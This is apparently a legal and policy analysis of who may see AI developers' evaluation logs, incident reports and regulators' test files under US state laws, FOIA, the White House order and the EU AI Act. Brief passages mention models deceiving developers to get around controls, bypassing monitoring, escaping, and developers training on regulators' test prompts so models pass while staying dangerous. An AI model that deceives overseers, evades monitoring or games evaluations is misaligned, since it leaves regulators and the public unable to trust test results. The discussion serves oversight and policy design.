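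The White House order on frontier models leaves a similar gap at the federal level. It calls for nondisclosure terms when developers give the government early access to a model, but it doesn't mention Congress. Agencies must apply the order consistently with existing law, so a nondisclosure promise made under the order can't remove any power Congress already has to demand information. A developer can't enforce the order in court, though it might be able to enforce a signed agreement.

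In its analysis of the order, the law firm Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine the confidentiality terms before opting in. It also warned that a subpoena could later cover information about software flaws that companies share through the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the order sets up to coordinate repairs. A sensible agreement would require the agency to notify the developer of any demand from Congress or a court. The developer could then argue for redactions or a closed session, which is safer than relying on the agency to refuse.

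### Asking the originator first

Governments that exchange sensitive documents often use a rule called *originator consent*. If one agency gives a report to a second and a third asks for it, the second must get the first agency's permission before sharing it. The first agency can agree, refuse or supply a redacted version itself, so it knows who has the report.

The rule protects the agency that shared the document more than it protects the developer. The agencies usually treat the body that supplied the document as its originator, even if the secrets in it belong to a company, so the developer has a say only if that body chooses to consult it.

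Under its procedural rules, when an accused company's advisers want wider access to someone else's document, the Commission first asks whoever submitted the document to agree, but it can decide without that agreement. Regulators could do the same before sharing a developer's commercial secrets with each other, giving the developer a few days to object. A veto would go too far, because the developer could use it to block the use of evidence against itself. If an attack is under way, regulators should share the material first and tell the developer afterwards.

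### One log with four holders

Suppose a safety engineer believes her company is hiding a serious danger. She sends the California Attorney General the log of a test in which an unreleased model broke into a copy of a bank's network through an unknown flaw in widely used software. The Attorney General passes the log to a federal agency for a technical opinion, and the agency hires a contractor to repeat the attack. With the agency's approval, the contractor sends the log to a government AI institute abroad that is studying the same model.

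The log comes from an employee because the developer may not have had to report the test. A successful hacking test may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Such incidents generally involve actual harm, or a model that, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to get around controls.

| Holder | What limits its use of the log | Whom it must tell about a leak |
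|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | The duty to "strongly consider" certain risks before sharing | SB 53 names nobody |
| Federal agency | Federal secrecy law and any terms California obtained | Anyone those terms name |
| Contractor | Its contract with the agency | The agency, if the contract requires it |
| Foreign institute | Its own country's law and any agreement it signed | Anyone the agreement names |

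California's need-to-know rule doesn't apply to the log because the log isn't a report on internal use. The Attorney General could make the federal agency sign confidentiality terms, but SB 53 doesn't require those terms. The exemption from California's public-records law won't bind a federal office either.

Federal employees face criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets, but the most dangerous part of the log, the attack, may not be a trade secret. The nondisclosure terms in the White House order don't cover the log, because they apply to models that developers volunteer, and this is a log that a state supplied.

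The contractor may also work for a rival developer. The European Commission would have to consider that before appointing an outside expert, while the American agency would have to address it in the contract. The contract should also prohibit the contractor from sending the log abroad. If the agency sent it instead, the agency could set the terms and would know exactly what the institute had received.

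Suppose someone steals the log from the foreign institute. If each holder warns only the one that gave it the log, and takes 72 hours to do so, the warning passes from the institute to the contractor, the agency, the Attorney General and then the developer, which hears about the theft after 12 days. The warning might also never reach the developer. If each of the four messages had a 10% chance of never being sent (an invented figure), the developer would hear about the theft only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time.

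The Attorney General could prevent much of this with a short agreement before the first transfer. It would require consent for every further transfer, bind each new recipient to the same terms and require every holder to report a leak directly to the Attorney General within 24 hours. The agreement could also limit what each recipient gets. The contractor needs the attack but not the model's scores on other tests, and the foreign institute may need only a description of the method.

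The federal agency should tell the company that makes the vulnerable software about the flaw, perhaps through the clearinghouse, as soon as the contractor confirms that the attack works. If the company fixes the software before the log is stolen, the theft does far less damage.

Warning the developer is more delicate because it could expose the engineer, who is one of perhaps only five employees able to open that log. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against her and protects employees' confidentiality in the Attorney General's annual report. But it doesn't include that confidentiality among the risks officials must consider before passing her report on. The Attorney General should therefore write the warning, and it should describe what the thief can now do but not how the state got the log.

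## Whether the developer may inspect what the regulator holds

A developer under investigation will want to know what is in the regulator's file. The developer sent some of the documents itself, others may come from rivals, complainants or whistleblowers, and officials will have added their own memos and the logs of any tests they ran on the model. The regulator needs a different access rule for each kind of document, because a developer learns nothing new from rereading its own report but could invalidate a test by seeing the questions.

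### The developer's own submissions

Two American statutes let a company inspect what it handed over. One, the U.S. Code's *Custodian of documents, answers and transcripts*, covers Justice Department antitrust investigations. A custodian holds the documents, and the company that produced them may examine them, or send a representative to do so, on reasonable terms that the Attorney General sets. People outside the Department need the company's consent to see them, with some exceptions, including one for Congress.

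The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 57b–2* creates the same right at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. The right applies only to material the FTC obtained by compulsory process while investigating a possible violation. A developer that volunteers its evaluation logs doesn't have this right, so it should ask for equivalent terms in writing before sending the logs.

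Developers usually keep copies of what they submit, but they may still need to check the regulator's copy. An engineer may have deleted the original, or a report may exist in two versions and nobody remembers which one the regulator received. The regulator has little reason to refuse, as long as it confirms that the person asking represents the developer and shows them a clean copy, since an official's highlighting would reveal where the investigation is heading.

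The European Commission's procedural rules contain no separate right to see one's own submissions. Read literally, they require a developer to wait for the preliminary findings, like anyone else who wants access to the file. The Commission could avoid most of this inconvenience by listing the hash of each file in the acknowledgement of receipt it already sends. The developer could then work out from its own records which version the Commission holds.

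The American statutes give the right of inspection to the person who "produced" the material, meaning whoever handed it over. A developer therefore has no right under them to inspect a log that a whistleblower leaked, even if the developer's engineers created it. It can't use the statutes to find out which log an employee leaked and perhaps identify the employee.

### Documents from rivals and complainants

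A developer can't answer an accusation properly without seeing the evidence for it. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone access to their own file, subject to legitimate confidentiality and business secrecy. Article 8 of the procedural rules applies this right to AI developers that face a fine. Access widens in stages:

1. Before the preliminary findings, the developer gets no access to the file.
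2. After the findings, the developer can ask for access and receives every document they mention, with secrets redacted.
3. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the whole file without redactions. The developer chooses them and gives the Commission their names in advance.
4. Within a week of getting access, these outsiders can ask the Commission to give the developer a redacted version of a further document, or to admit more outside advisers. The Commission may agree only exceptionally, if the developer can't properly exercise its right to be heard otherwise.

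Lawyers call the group in the third step a *confidentiality ring*. Its members sign terms of disclosure and may not reveal the documents or their content to anyone who hasn't signed. The Commission decides how long they have access and whether they read the files electronically or at its premises.

Confidentiality rings are older than the AI Act. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci cites the RegioJet case, in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that national courts could use them for evidence in competition disputes. He also describes the court's 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment, on a credit-scoring company that refused to explain an automated decision. The court held that a company can't refuse access merely by calling something a trade secret, and that an authority or court has to weigh secrecy against access in each case. Gauci complained in 2025 that the AI Act had no structured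 procedure for disclosing secrets in confidence. The 2026 rules now provide one, but only for developers that have received preliminary findings.

The ring has exceptions. The Commission may withhold or partly redact a document even from outside advisers if the likely harm to whoever submitted it outweighs its importance for the defence. This might protect a small company that complains about a much larger supplier, if a leak could put it out of business. The Commission may also hand out redacted documents instead of setting up a ring, to avoid disproportionate delay or administrative work. That could be reasonable for a case with 30 documents, but a developer would object if the Commission did it just because a ring is a lot of work.

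Making developers wait until the preliminary findings to inspect the file protects an investigation while officials are still gathering evidence. A company that knew what officials had found so far could prepare its witnesses or delete the remaining logs. But officials may spend months on a mistake that an engineer could have corrected in an hour, and may be reluctant to drop an accusation once they have made it formally. They can reduce this risk by asking the developer specific factual questions before issuing their findings.

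Anyone who gets documents through Article 8 may use them only for the case or for related proceedings under the AI Act. A developer may not use a rival's documents to improve its own product, or the Commission's test prompts to train its next model, though officials would struggle to detect either.

### Why the developer's engineers can't join the ring

The ring excludes anyone who works for the developer on the day the Commission sets the terms. This makes sense for a rival's training recipe, because an engineer who has read it can't ignore it when designing the developer's next training run. Lawyers are easier to separate from the business, and outside lawyers are easier still.

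Excluding the developer's employees from the file causes more trouble in an AI case than in many competition cases. An outside economist can analyse a market using methods that other economists know, but a strange model output may come from a quirk in the developer's own software that only three or four employees understand. An outside expert may not recognise the quirk, and may be unable to describe the output to those employees without revealing what is in the file.

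Suppose a rival's complaint includes a recording in which the model appears to steal a password. The outside expert notices that the password appears in the log before the model asks for it. An employee of the developer might know at once that its logging tool writes entries in the wrong order when the system is busy. The expert can ask in general terms whether the tool ever does this, but must know enough to suspect it first.

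A former employee of the developer could join the ring. Article 8 doesn't expressly exclude an engineer who left last month and now works for a consultancy, as long as their relationship with the developer isn't comparable to employment. The engineer would understand the software, although the Commission might reasonably worry about their independence. If they returned to the developer, the three-year duty to report new jobs would apply.

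The short deadline for answering the preliminary findings adds to the difficulty. The minimum is 21 days, up from 14 in the draft that PPC Land (2026) described. If the ring gets access on day 3, it must request any redacted version for the developer's staff by day 10. If the rival then objects and the Commission uses the two one-week periods in its confidentiality procedure, the staff will see the document on day 24 at the earliest, after a 21-day deadline has passed. A developer in this position should ask for more time early, because the Commission can extend the deadline only if the request arrives before the deadline expires.

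The Commission could make better use of redaction. Engineers often need only a few technical details, such as timestamps, error messages and software versions, which may not be secret. In the password example, a page that showed the timestamps but not the rival's name or methods would be enough.

### The regulator's internal analysis

Article 8 excludes from inspection the internal documents of the Commission, the scientific panel and national authorities, along with their correspondence. Officials need to be able to write down theories that may turn out to be wrong and admit weaknesses in a case. If the developer could read every memo, officials would probably discuss these things by telephone and leave no record.

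But the Commission can't keep the basis of its decision secret by calling it internal. *Commission v United Parcel Service* (2019), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the closest precedent, a merger case. In 2013 the Commission stopped the delivery company UPS from buying its competitor TNT Express. It relied mainly on an econometric model, a statistical calculation that predicted higher prices in most of the markets concerned. The final model differed considerably from the one the Commission had shown UPS, and UPS never had a chance to comment on the changes.

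The EU's General Court annulled the decision, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2019. UPS only had to show that the Commission's failure to disclose the final model had deprived it of a chance, even a slight one, to defend itself better. It didn't have to prove that disclosure would have changed the Commission's decision.

Like that econometric model, an evaluation of an AI model produces a result that depends on choices others could dispute. Evaluators choose the prompts, how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and what counts as a harmful answer. If the Commission rescored a test under a stricter rule after sending its preliminary findings, the UPS judgment suggests that it would have to show the developer the new rule and let it respond.

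The precedent comes from merger control, and courts haven't yet applied it to the AI Act. It also doesn't settle whether the developer may see the test prompts. A developer that reads them can make them useless for the next evaluation, whereas UPS couldn't make the Commission's calculation useless for the next merger by reading it.

### Keeping test logs from the developer

When officials test a model through the developer's interface, their prompts and the model's answers pass through the developer's servers. The developer would normally record them, along with the account, time and software version. Article 2(3) lets the Commission stop this logging.

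The March 2026 draft would have let the Commission make developers "disable and remove" such logging. The final text keeps only "disable", so it doesn't clearly let officials order a developer to delete records made before the instruction. The Commission therefore needs to give the order before the first prompt. According to PPC Land, AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that developers couldn't contest the terms of access before complying. The final rules don't add a procedure for that, although a developer could presumably challenge the Commission's decision in court.

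Developers had already accepted a similar restriction voluntarily. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) promise not to store or analyse the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without their express permission. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also names non-logging as a way for evaluators to protect their tests.

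If the logs are switched off, the developer will have trouble noticing when a criminal steals the Commission's login, which may give access to a version without safeguards. The developer also loses its own record of the test and has to rely on the Commission's. The Commission should therefore keep a complete log and give the developer a salted hash of it on the day of the test, so that outside experts can later check the log in the file against the hash.

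The Commission also has to trust the developer to comply, because the developer runs the servers. The Commission could avoid this by testing the model in its own secure environment, but it would then need a copy of the weights.

### What happens when a model has seen the test

Officials want to reuse tests because good ones are expensive to write and using the same test makes models easier to compare. Reuse stops working once a test's prompts get into a model's training data.

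The best recent evidence comes from published tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 preprint, examined four base models, the raw models that developers later refine into products. The researchers gave each model a question from a test and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers, though none of this was in their input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval along with their reference solutions, and in one case copied a typing error.

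The researchers then recalculated the scores, giving no credit for leaked questions. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, dropping it from first to last among the four models. This is harsh, because a model may be able to solve some leaked questions without memorising them. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points, so contamination on this scale isn't inevitable.

The preprint also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a more fully trained model, stated grading rules that its instructions didn't contain in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. One task was to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that a hidden test would check. This evidence is weaker than a word-for-word copy because the model might have learned those ranges from a music textbook, and an automatic judge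 counted the cases.

None of these tests was a regulator's private set. The results show what can happen once a test gets into the training data, but not how often a developer would put it there after an investigation. Developers' incentives also differ between tests, since they want high scores on a programming test but few harmful answers on a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks. A developer that trained on the regulator's prompts would teach the model to refuse them, but the model might still answer similar requests. The model would then pass the test while remaining dangerous, which is worse for the public than having no test result.

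### What the developer can't do without the logs

Evaluators make mistakes, and a developer that never sees the log can't find them. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of AI safety institutes, includes debugging as a step in running an automated evaluation. Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, evaluation teams should have enough engineers to inspect results for software bugs. These checks mostly happen before anyone makes an accusation, so when a company faces a large fine, someone other than the accuser should repeat them.

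The developer also needs to reproduce the result. The Code defines reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same input data, code and conditions. Without the prompts, the developer can only run a similar test. If the developer then gets a better result, nobody will know whether the Commission made a mistake or the new prompts were easier.

A dangerous answer may also mean that the model needs urgent repair. If a model has given an official a working attack on hospital software, the developer needs to know how the request got past its safeguards, and it can't wait for preliminary findings that may be months away. Article 8 shouldn't prevent the Commission from sending a short warning, because a warning is not access to the file. Developers may use documents from the file only for the purposes of the proceedings. Read strictly, that limit would stop a developer from using a transcript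 disclosed later to repair its model. The Commission should expressly permit repairs whenever it discloses a transcript, but still forbid the developer to train on the prompts.

### Sharing part of the test

*Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, suggests that evaluators may hide the test cases but not the requirements. If a public specification asks a program to read two file formats, a hidden test can use any file in those formats but can't require a third format. In a safety evaluation, the developer should know what counts as a harmful answer and how many attempts the model got, but it doesn't need the wording of each prompt to understand the standard.

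The Commission could release the whole test once it stops using it. Outside researchers could then check the Commission's work, but the release would come far too late for a developer with three weeks to respond. Some retired prompts, such as a detailed request about making a weapon, would still be too dangerous to release, and a developer could use others to predict what the next test will contain.

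The Commission could instead disclose a sample of transcripts, which often reveals a systematic error while exposing far fewer prompts. SecureBio, which assesses models, shares some of its tasks with no outside body and compares models' results on those with results on its other tasks. After disclosing a sample, the Commission could likewise compare a later model's responses to the disclosed prompts and the private ones. If the model refused nearly all the disclosed prompts but answered many of the private ones, the Commission would have good reason to suspect that the developer had trained it on the sample.

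A third possibility is for a neutral expert to repeat the test and tell both sides the result. This keeps the prompts secret, but repeating a flawed test produces the same flawed result, so the expert must also be free to examine the prompts and the scoring. In a less formal version, outside organisations gave Anthropic summaries of their early findings so that the company could reproduce them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). That works well between parties who trust each other, but a developer fighting a fine will want to see more than a summary.

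### A dispute over 400 private prompts

Suppose the Commission sends a model 400 private prompts, each asking for help with a cyberattack. Its scoring program marks 48 answers, or 12%, as harmful. The developer had told the Commission that its safeguards kept the rate below 5%. The preliminary findings allege that the safeguards are inadequate and that the developer's statement was misleading. The developer says the test is wrong. (All the figures are invented.)

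Chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If the prompts are a fair sample of such requests, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, so the true rate is probably between 9% and 15%. The developer has to find a fault in the settings, the scoring or the prompts. The Commission could let it look for one without giving up the whole test:

| Material | Developer's engineers | Outside lawyers and experts |
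|---|---|---|
| Model version, filters, tools and other settings | All | All |
| Definition of a harmful answer | All | All |
| Scoring program | A description | The full program |
| The 48 answers marked harmful, with their prompts | 10, chosen at random | All 48 |
| The other 352 answers, with their prompts | None | All, at the Commission's premises |

The test settings are the first thing to check, because they can settle the dispute in a day. If the Commission tested a version without the filters that customers get, its 12% figure and the developer's 5% figure may both be correct. The engineers can check this without reading any prompts.

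The developer could also argue that the scoring was wrong. Perhaps the program looked for certain technical words and marked an answer as harmful when the model had only repeated the request and refused it. To bring the rate below 5%, at most 19 harmful answers could remain, so at least 29 of the 48 would have to be errors. With 29 errors, the chance that 10 transcripts chosen at random from the 48 contained none of them would be about 1 in 70,000. Ten transcripts without an error would practically rule out the developer's argument, and the Commission would have disclosed just 2.5% of its prompts.

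The ten prompts have to be drawn at random, because an official could otherwise pick the clearest failures. The outside lawyers could watch the draw. The Commission should then retire those ten prompts and write new ones. It should also have written the original 400 in varied ways, since ten prompts from the same template would reveal the other 390.

The outside experts should read all 48 harmful answers, which takes four hours at five minutes each. They should also read some of the other 352, because a program that wrongly marks refusals as harmful may also miss harmful answers. They might find that a prompt asked for something harmless, such as an explanation of a famous old virus. If they need an engineer's help with a transcript, they can ask the Commission for a redacted version.

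The rules don't guarantee this much access to the prompts. The ring covers "all documents" in the Commission's file, but Article 8 also excludes the Commission's confidential information and internal documents, and officials could argue that a private test is both. The exception for harm to whoever submitted a document doesn't apply easily, because nobody submitted the test. The Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. After the UPS judgment, fining a developer over a test that not even its outside experts had seen would be a considerable risk for the Commission.

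If the two sides still disagree, a neutral expert could run all 400 prompts again on the same version of the model, with the developer's logging turned off and the scoring corrected. This is possible only if the developer has kept that version. The procedural rules don't provide for a jointly chosen expert, but nothing in them seems to prevent the Commission from agreeing to one. The expert may not get exactly 48 harmful answers again, because models can answer the same prompt differently each time.

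Suppose the expert reads the original answers and finds that 31 of the 48 were refusals and that the program missed no harmful answers. That leaves 17 harmful answers, or 4.25%, and the Commission should withdraw the finding. If only 6 were refusals, 42 harmful answers remain, or 10.5%, and the developer's claim of less than 5% was still wrong. The developer would then have to repair its safeguards, and the Commission could check the repair with prompts the developer has never seen.

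## Requests from the public, and the case for publishing

A journalist who suspects that a developer played down a failed safety test may ask a regulator for the file. A university researcher may want the same file to check the statistics, and a rival may want it to copy the method. Officials can't realistically release the file to the journalist and the researcher but keep it from the rival, because anyone who receives it can pass it on.

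### Requests to American federal agencies

The 1966 Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to see federal agencies' records unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4, which matters most for developers' files, covers trade secrets, and also commercial or financial information "obtained from a person and privileged or confidential".

The leading case on the word "confidential" is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture (USDA) for each participating shop's annual food-stamp sales from 2005 to 2010. The USDA released the shops' names and addresses but withheld the sales figures.

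At the time, many courts used versions of a 1974 test that treated a company's information as confidential only if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. At the trial, USDA witnesses said that shops use models of consumer behaviour to choose new sites. These models rely on estimates of rivals' sales, which are slow and expensive to produce, and real figures would make the models more accurate. The judge accepted that release could do some harm but not that the harm would be substantial, and ordered the USDA to release the figures.

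The Supreme Court reversed that order because the statute doesn't mention substantial harm. The majority held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is necessary.

This makes it much easier for an AI developer to defend keeping its documents secret. Under the old test, someone had to show how a rival would benefit from seeing an evaluation report. Now the main question is how the company normally treats such reports, so an embarrassing result can qualify as confidential as easily as a training recipe. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among the groups that urged the Court to uphold the order to release the figures.

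The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, written for other agencies, describes the decision as overturning more than forty years of precedent. The Court left open whether the government must have promised confidentiality, and the Department's position is that it need not have, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader* (2019). Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4* explains that information a company keeps private is confidential if nothing indicated, when the company submitted it, that the government would publish it. Several courts have since agreed that a company needn't prove it received an assurance, according to Crowell & Moring's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*.

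If an agency says nothing about publication, the developer therefore benefits. A federal agency that wants to publish summaries of the models it tests should say so before the first developer sends anything, because the files will be much harder to release if it decides later.

Agencies still have to justify what they withhold. In a case about the drug used in federal executions, the Bureau of Prisons withheld all information that could identify companies in the drug's supply chain. The D.C. Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that the Bureau hadn't explained in enough detail why this information was commercial and confidential. An agency that refuses to release an AI evaluation log should expect to explain what kinds of entries the log contains and why the developer keeps them private.

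Exemption 4 also fits some AI records badly. It covers information "obtained from a person", a term that includes companies. If government staff write the prompts and run the test themselves, the agency will have to argue that it obtained the resulting log from the developer because the developer's model produced the answers. A working attack on hospital software may be dangerous but not be anyone's commercial information. In both cases the agency may need another exemption, such as the one for classified records.

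### Suing to stop a release

An exemption lets an agency withhold a record but doesn't necessarily forbid the agency to release it. The South Dakota newspaper therefore argued that winning the case wouldn't help the retailers, since the USDA could still choose to publish the figures. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed only because the government had stated unequivocally that it wouldn't release the figures unless a court ordered it to.

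A company that gets no such promise can sue to block a release. According to the Department of Justice's *OIP Guidance*, the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that businesses may challenge a planned release of their information under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agencies' decisions. Lawyers call this a "reverse FOIA" suit because the company wants to prevent a release rather than obtain one.

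The company can sue in time only if it knows about the request. Briefing Papers' *FOIA Exemption 4 After Argus Leader* (2022), a guide for lawyers, treats coordination with the submitter as part of the agency's response. In the food-stamp case, the USDA chose not to appeal after it lost at trial, but it alerted the retailers so a trade association could take over the case, which it won.

This procedure is less suited to protecting other people who might be harmed by a release. As with the European Commission's confidentiality procedure, a developer may not bother to object to the release of an old log that could still help someone attack another company's software. For such records, the agency should consider who could be attacked using the contents as well as who submitted them.

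### Requests to European authorities

Article 42 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to access EU institutions' documents. A journalist who asks for a developer's file would rely on this right, which is separate from an accused company's right to see the case against it.

The AI Act's confidentiality rules limit what the European Commission may release, but the Commission shouldn't withhold information just because a developer labels it confidential. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, draw on a group of judgments about public contracts. In the 2022 *Antea Polska* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a public body may not automatically accept a bidder's claim that its bid contains trade secrets, but must make the bidder substantiate the claim and then assess it. Even if the claim is valid, the body must disclose the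 essential content in neutral form as far as possible, for example in a summary.

If this approach applied to a 60-page evaluation report, the Commission couldn't refuse a request for it with a single sentence about trade secrets. It might release the date, the type of test and the general result, but withhold the prompts and the model's settings. The comparison has limits, because a journalist usually doesn't need the information to challenge a decision in court, as a losing bidder does.

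Margoni and King call their approach "authority-mediated" secrecy, meaning that an independent body decides each claim and records its reasons, which a court can review. They would presume openness unless the developer proved that secrecy is necessary. They also argue that "confidential business information" in the AI Act should cover nothing beyond trade secrets. This would stop a company from using the vaguer term to protect information that fails the trade secret test. But their reading is hard to reconcile with the Commission's procedural rules, which protect "other confidential information" as well as business secrets.

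### What the state AI laws keep secret

Officials in California, Illinois and New York have much less to decide, because their states' AI laws exempt whole categories of documents from public-records laws, regardless of what a particular document contains.

| Document | California | Illinois | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Risk assessments on a developer's internal use of its models | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
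| Reports from employees responsible for safety risks | Exempt | Exempt | No such category |
| Unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers in the state's hands | No audit duty | Exempt | No audit duty |
| First annual report on incidents | From January 2027 | By January 2029 | From January 2028 |

Governor Hochul signed New York's amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also exempts any report that the state's new AI office passes to another government body, so a reporter can't get around the exemption by asking a second New York agency for its copy. Like California's exemption, however, New York's doesn't bind federal offices or other states.

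The bill's exemption for risk assessments mistakenly refers to section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislators intended, since the bill also requires the office to receive these assessments confidentially. New York should still correct the reference so that requesters can't use it to challenge the exemption.

California's constitution requires legislators to justify any new limit on public access. The Legislature justified limiting access to the reports by saying they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, but it didn't mention trade secrets.

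That reason holds in the first days after an incident, when an attacker could still use the same weakness, but it doesn't justify keeping a report secret after everyone has repaired the fault. It also applies to some reports less than others, because incident reports need so little detail. Officials could release many of them with a sentence or two removed, but the exemption covers the whole document and has no end date.

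None of the lists expressly covers an evaluation log that a state attorney general demands during an investigation. The log would need protection under another part of the state's public-records law, unless it was attached to one of the exempt reports.

### What the annual reports will reveal

Instead of releasing the individual reports, California, Illinois and New York will each produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. California's Attorney General will also produce one about employees' reports. Illinois and New York let officials add anything else they consider relevant to the safety of these models and recommend changes to the law. All three states forbid officials to include information that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

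The agencies must send these reports to the governor and legislators. The provisions don't expressly require anyone to post them online, but a document sent to a whole legislature is unlikely to stay private for long.

Aggregation protects identities well when there are thousands of cases. A health department can publish the number of hospital infections in a state without identifying a patient. But only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and few events meet the narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so regulators may receive two reports in a typical year, or none.

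With so few cases, even anonymous information can identify a company. If the 2028 report mentions one incident, in which a model deceived its developer during internal use, and one large developer had suddenly postponed a release that spring, most readers will guess which company it was. To prevent this, officials would have to make the description so vague that nobody learns anything from it. A report of zero incidents would be even less useful, because readers couldn't tell whether the models had behaved well or the developers had failed to notice or report misbehavior.

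Reports of near misses, events that nearly became critical incidents, would give researchers more data. New York's office can consider further reporting and publication requirements, including for information after an incident. It could use this power to collect these reports and publish what developers changed afterwards.

### The case for publishing almost nothing

Regulators depend on companies to tell them what they don't already know. A developer reporting an incident may satisfy the law by writing only that a model "bypassed monitoring", but officials can't use the report to warn anyone else unless it explains exactly how. If the developer expects the report to become public, its lawyers will prefer to leave that explanation out.

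The food-stamp programme shows how a government can use a promise of secrecy to get information. The USDA had promised since at least 1978 to keep shops' figures private, and the U.S. Supreme Court presumed that the promise was meant to persuade shops to join and supply useful data. The White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models also relies on persuasion, because a developer that dislikes the terms can stay out.

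Publication could also reduce investment in research. A developer that spends months finding out that a training method doesn't work gains less if its rivals can read the result. Witnesses in the food-stamp trial described a similar advantage for rivals, who could make useful estimates of a shop's sales but would do better with the actual figures, which publication would give them for free.

Safety is another reason for caution, because officials review requests one at a time and attackers can combine the answers. One report might name the type of filter a developer uses, and another, released a year later, might mention that this type fails when a prompt is split into several parts. Neither official would have seen the danger, and the information could not be withdrawn once released.

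The argument from candour is the most persuasive of the three for voluntary submissions. It's weaker where the law compels a company to report and penalises silence, but it still has some force there, because a company can file a short, evasive report without saying anything false. The other two arguments justify hiding a method or an attack, but not the fact that a test took place or that the model failed it.

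### The case for publishing much more

Officials make mistakes, and a mistake in a secret file can go uncorrected for years. The AI Office is small, and the person who reads a log may be the only one there who understands it. As an invented example, suppose that person has a 60% chance of noticing a serious error in a developer's analysis. If ten outside researchers also read it, each with a 10% chance of noticing the error, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The chance that the error goes unnoticed then falls from 40% to about 14%. This calculation assumes that the readers work independently. If they all share the same blind spot, ten outside readers would help little more than one.

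Outsiders may also know things that the regulator doesn't, as when the European Commission learned of some AI agents' escapes from the press.

A regulator may have its own reasons to withhold documents. An agency that accepted a weak safety case will look bad if the model later causes harm, and officials may hope to work for the companies they supervise. New York's AI office will get its operating budget from assessments on large developers. The companies can't refuse to pay, so they have less influence than voluntary donors would, but the public will still want a way to check that the office isn't too lenient with them.

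People also need information to use their rights. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data partly so that copyright owners can find out whether their work was used and take action. Margoni and King argue that such a summary rarely reveals a trade secret, because large collections from the web are mostly available to anyone in the field. The valuable part is usually the instructions for selecting the data, which the Commission's template for these summaries doesn't require. Margoni and King consider the template too cautious because it leaves developers a lot of discretion and allows general descriptions where copyright owners would need dataset names.

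This reasoning is convincing for training data, because a novelist can't enforce her copyright without knowing whether a developer used her books. It doesn't extend easily to everything in a regulator's file. For example, nobody needs the text of a working cyberattack to enforce a right, although the owner of the vulnerable software needs a warning.

### Releasing part of the file

Most of this disagreement is about different parts of the same documents, so a regulator can often satisfy both sides by releasing some parts and not others. Gauci criticises the AI Act for not separating disclosure to the public from confidential disclosure to a regulator, which carries much less risk of copying. There are several steps between the two:

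| Form of release | What outsiders get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregated figures | The number and type of incidents | Too few cases to be both informative and anonymous |
| A neutral summary | What failed, how serious it was and whether the developer fixed it | Readers depend on whoever writes it |
| Delayed publication | The document itself, once its commercial secrets are old | Too late to influence the release of the model |
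| Access for vetted researchers | Independent findings based on the full file | The regulator may choose friendly researchers |

Margoni and King propose a version of this for training data. A public layer would name the major public and scraped sources, describe licensed collections by category, and give languages, dates and figures on how well the developer respected opt-outs. A confidential layer would contain the exact composition of private datasets, with a separate declaration for each claimed secret. Authorities or vetted outsiders could inspect this layer in a secure computing environment. The EU already has a model for vetting in its Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to online platforms' data.

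The two scholars also propose publishing a register of anonymised decisions on secrecy claims. If the AI Office had ruled that a rough figure for training compute wasn't secret, the next developer would know not to claim secrecy for one, and a journalist who was refused that figure could point to the ruling. The register would have the same difficulty with anonymity as the annual reports, but it matters less here because a reader can learn from the rule without knowing which company lost.

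Regulators should first publish a summary of evaluation results. They could do this when a developer releases a model, stating what they tested, how the model did and whether they disagreed with the developer's account. Vetted researchers could then check the summary against the full log and publish their conclusions. An independent body such as a national science academy should choose the researchers, since a regulator might avoid choosing its critics.

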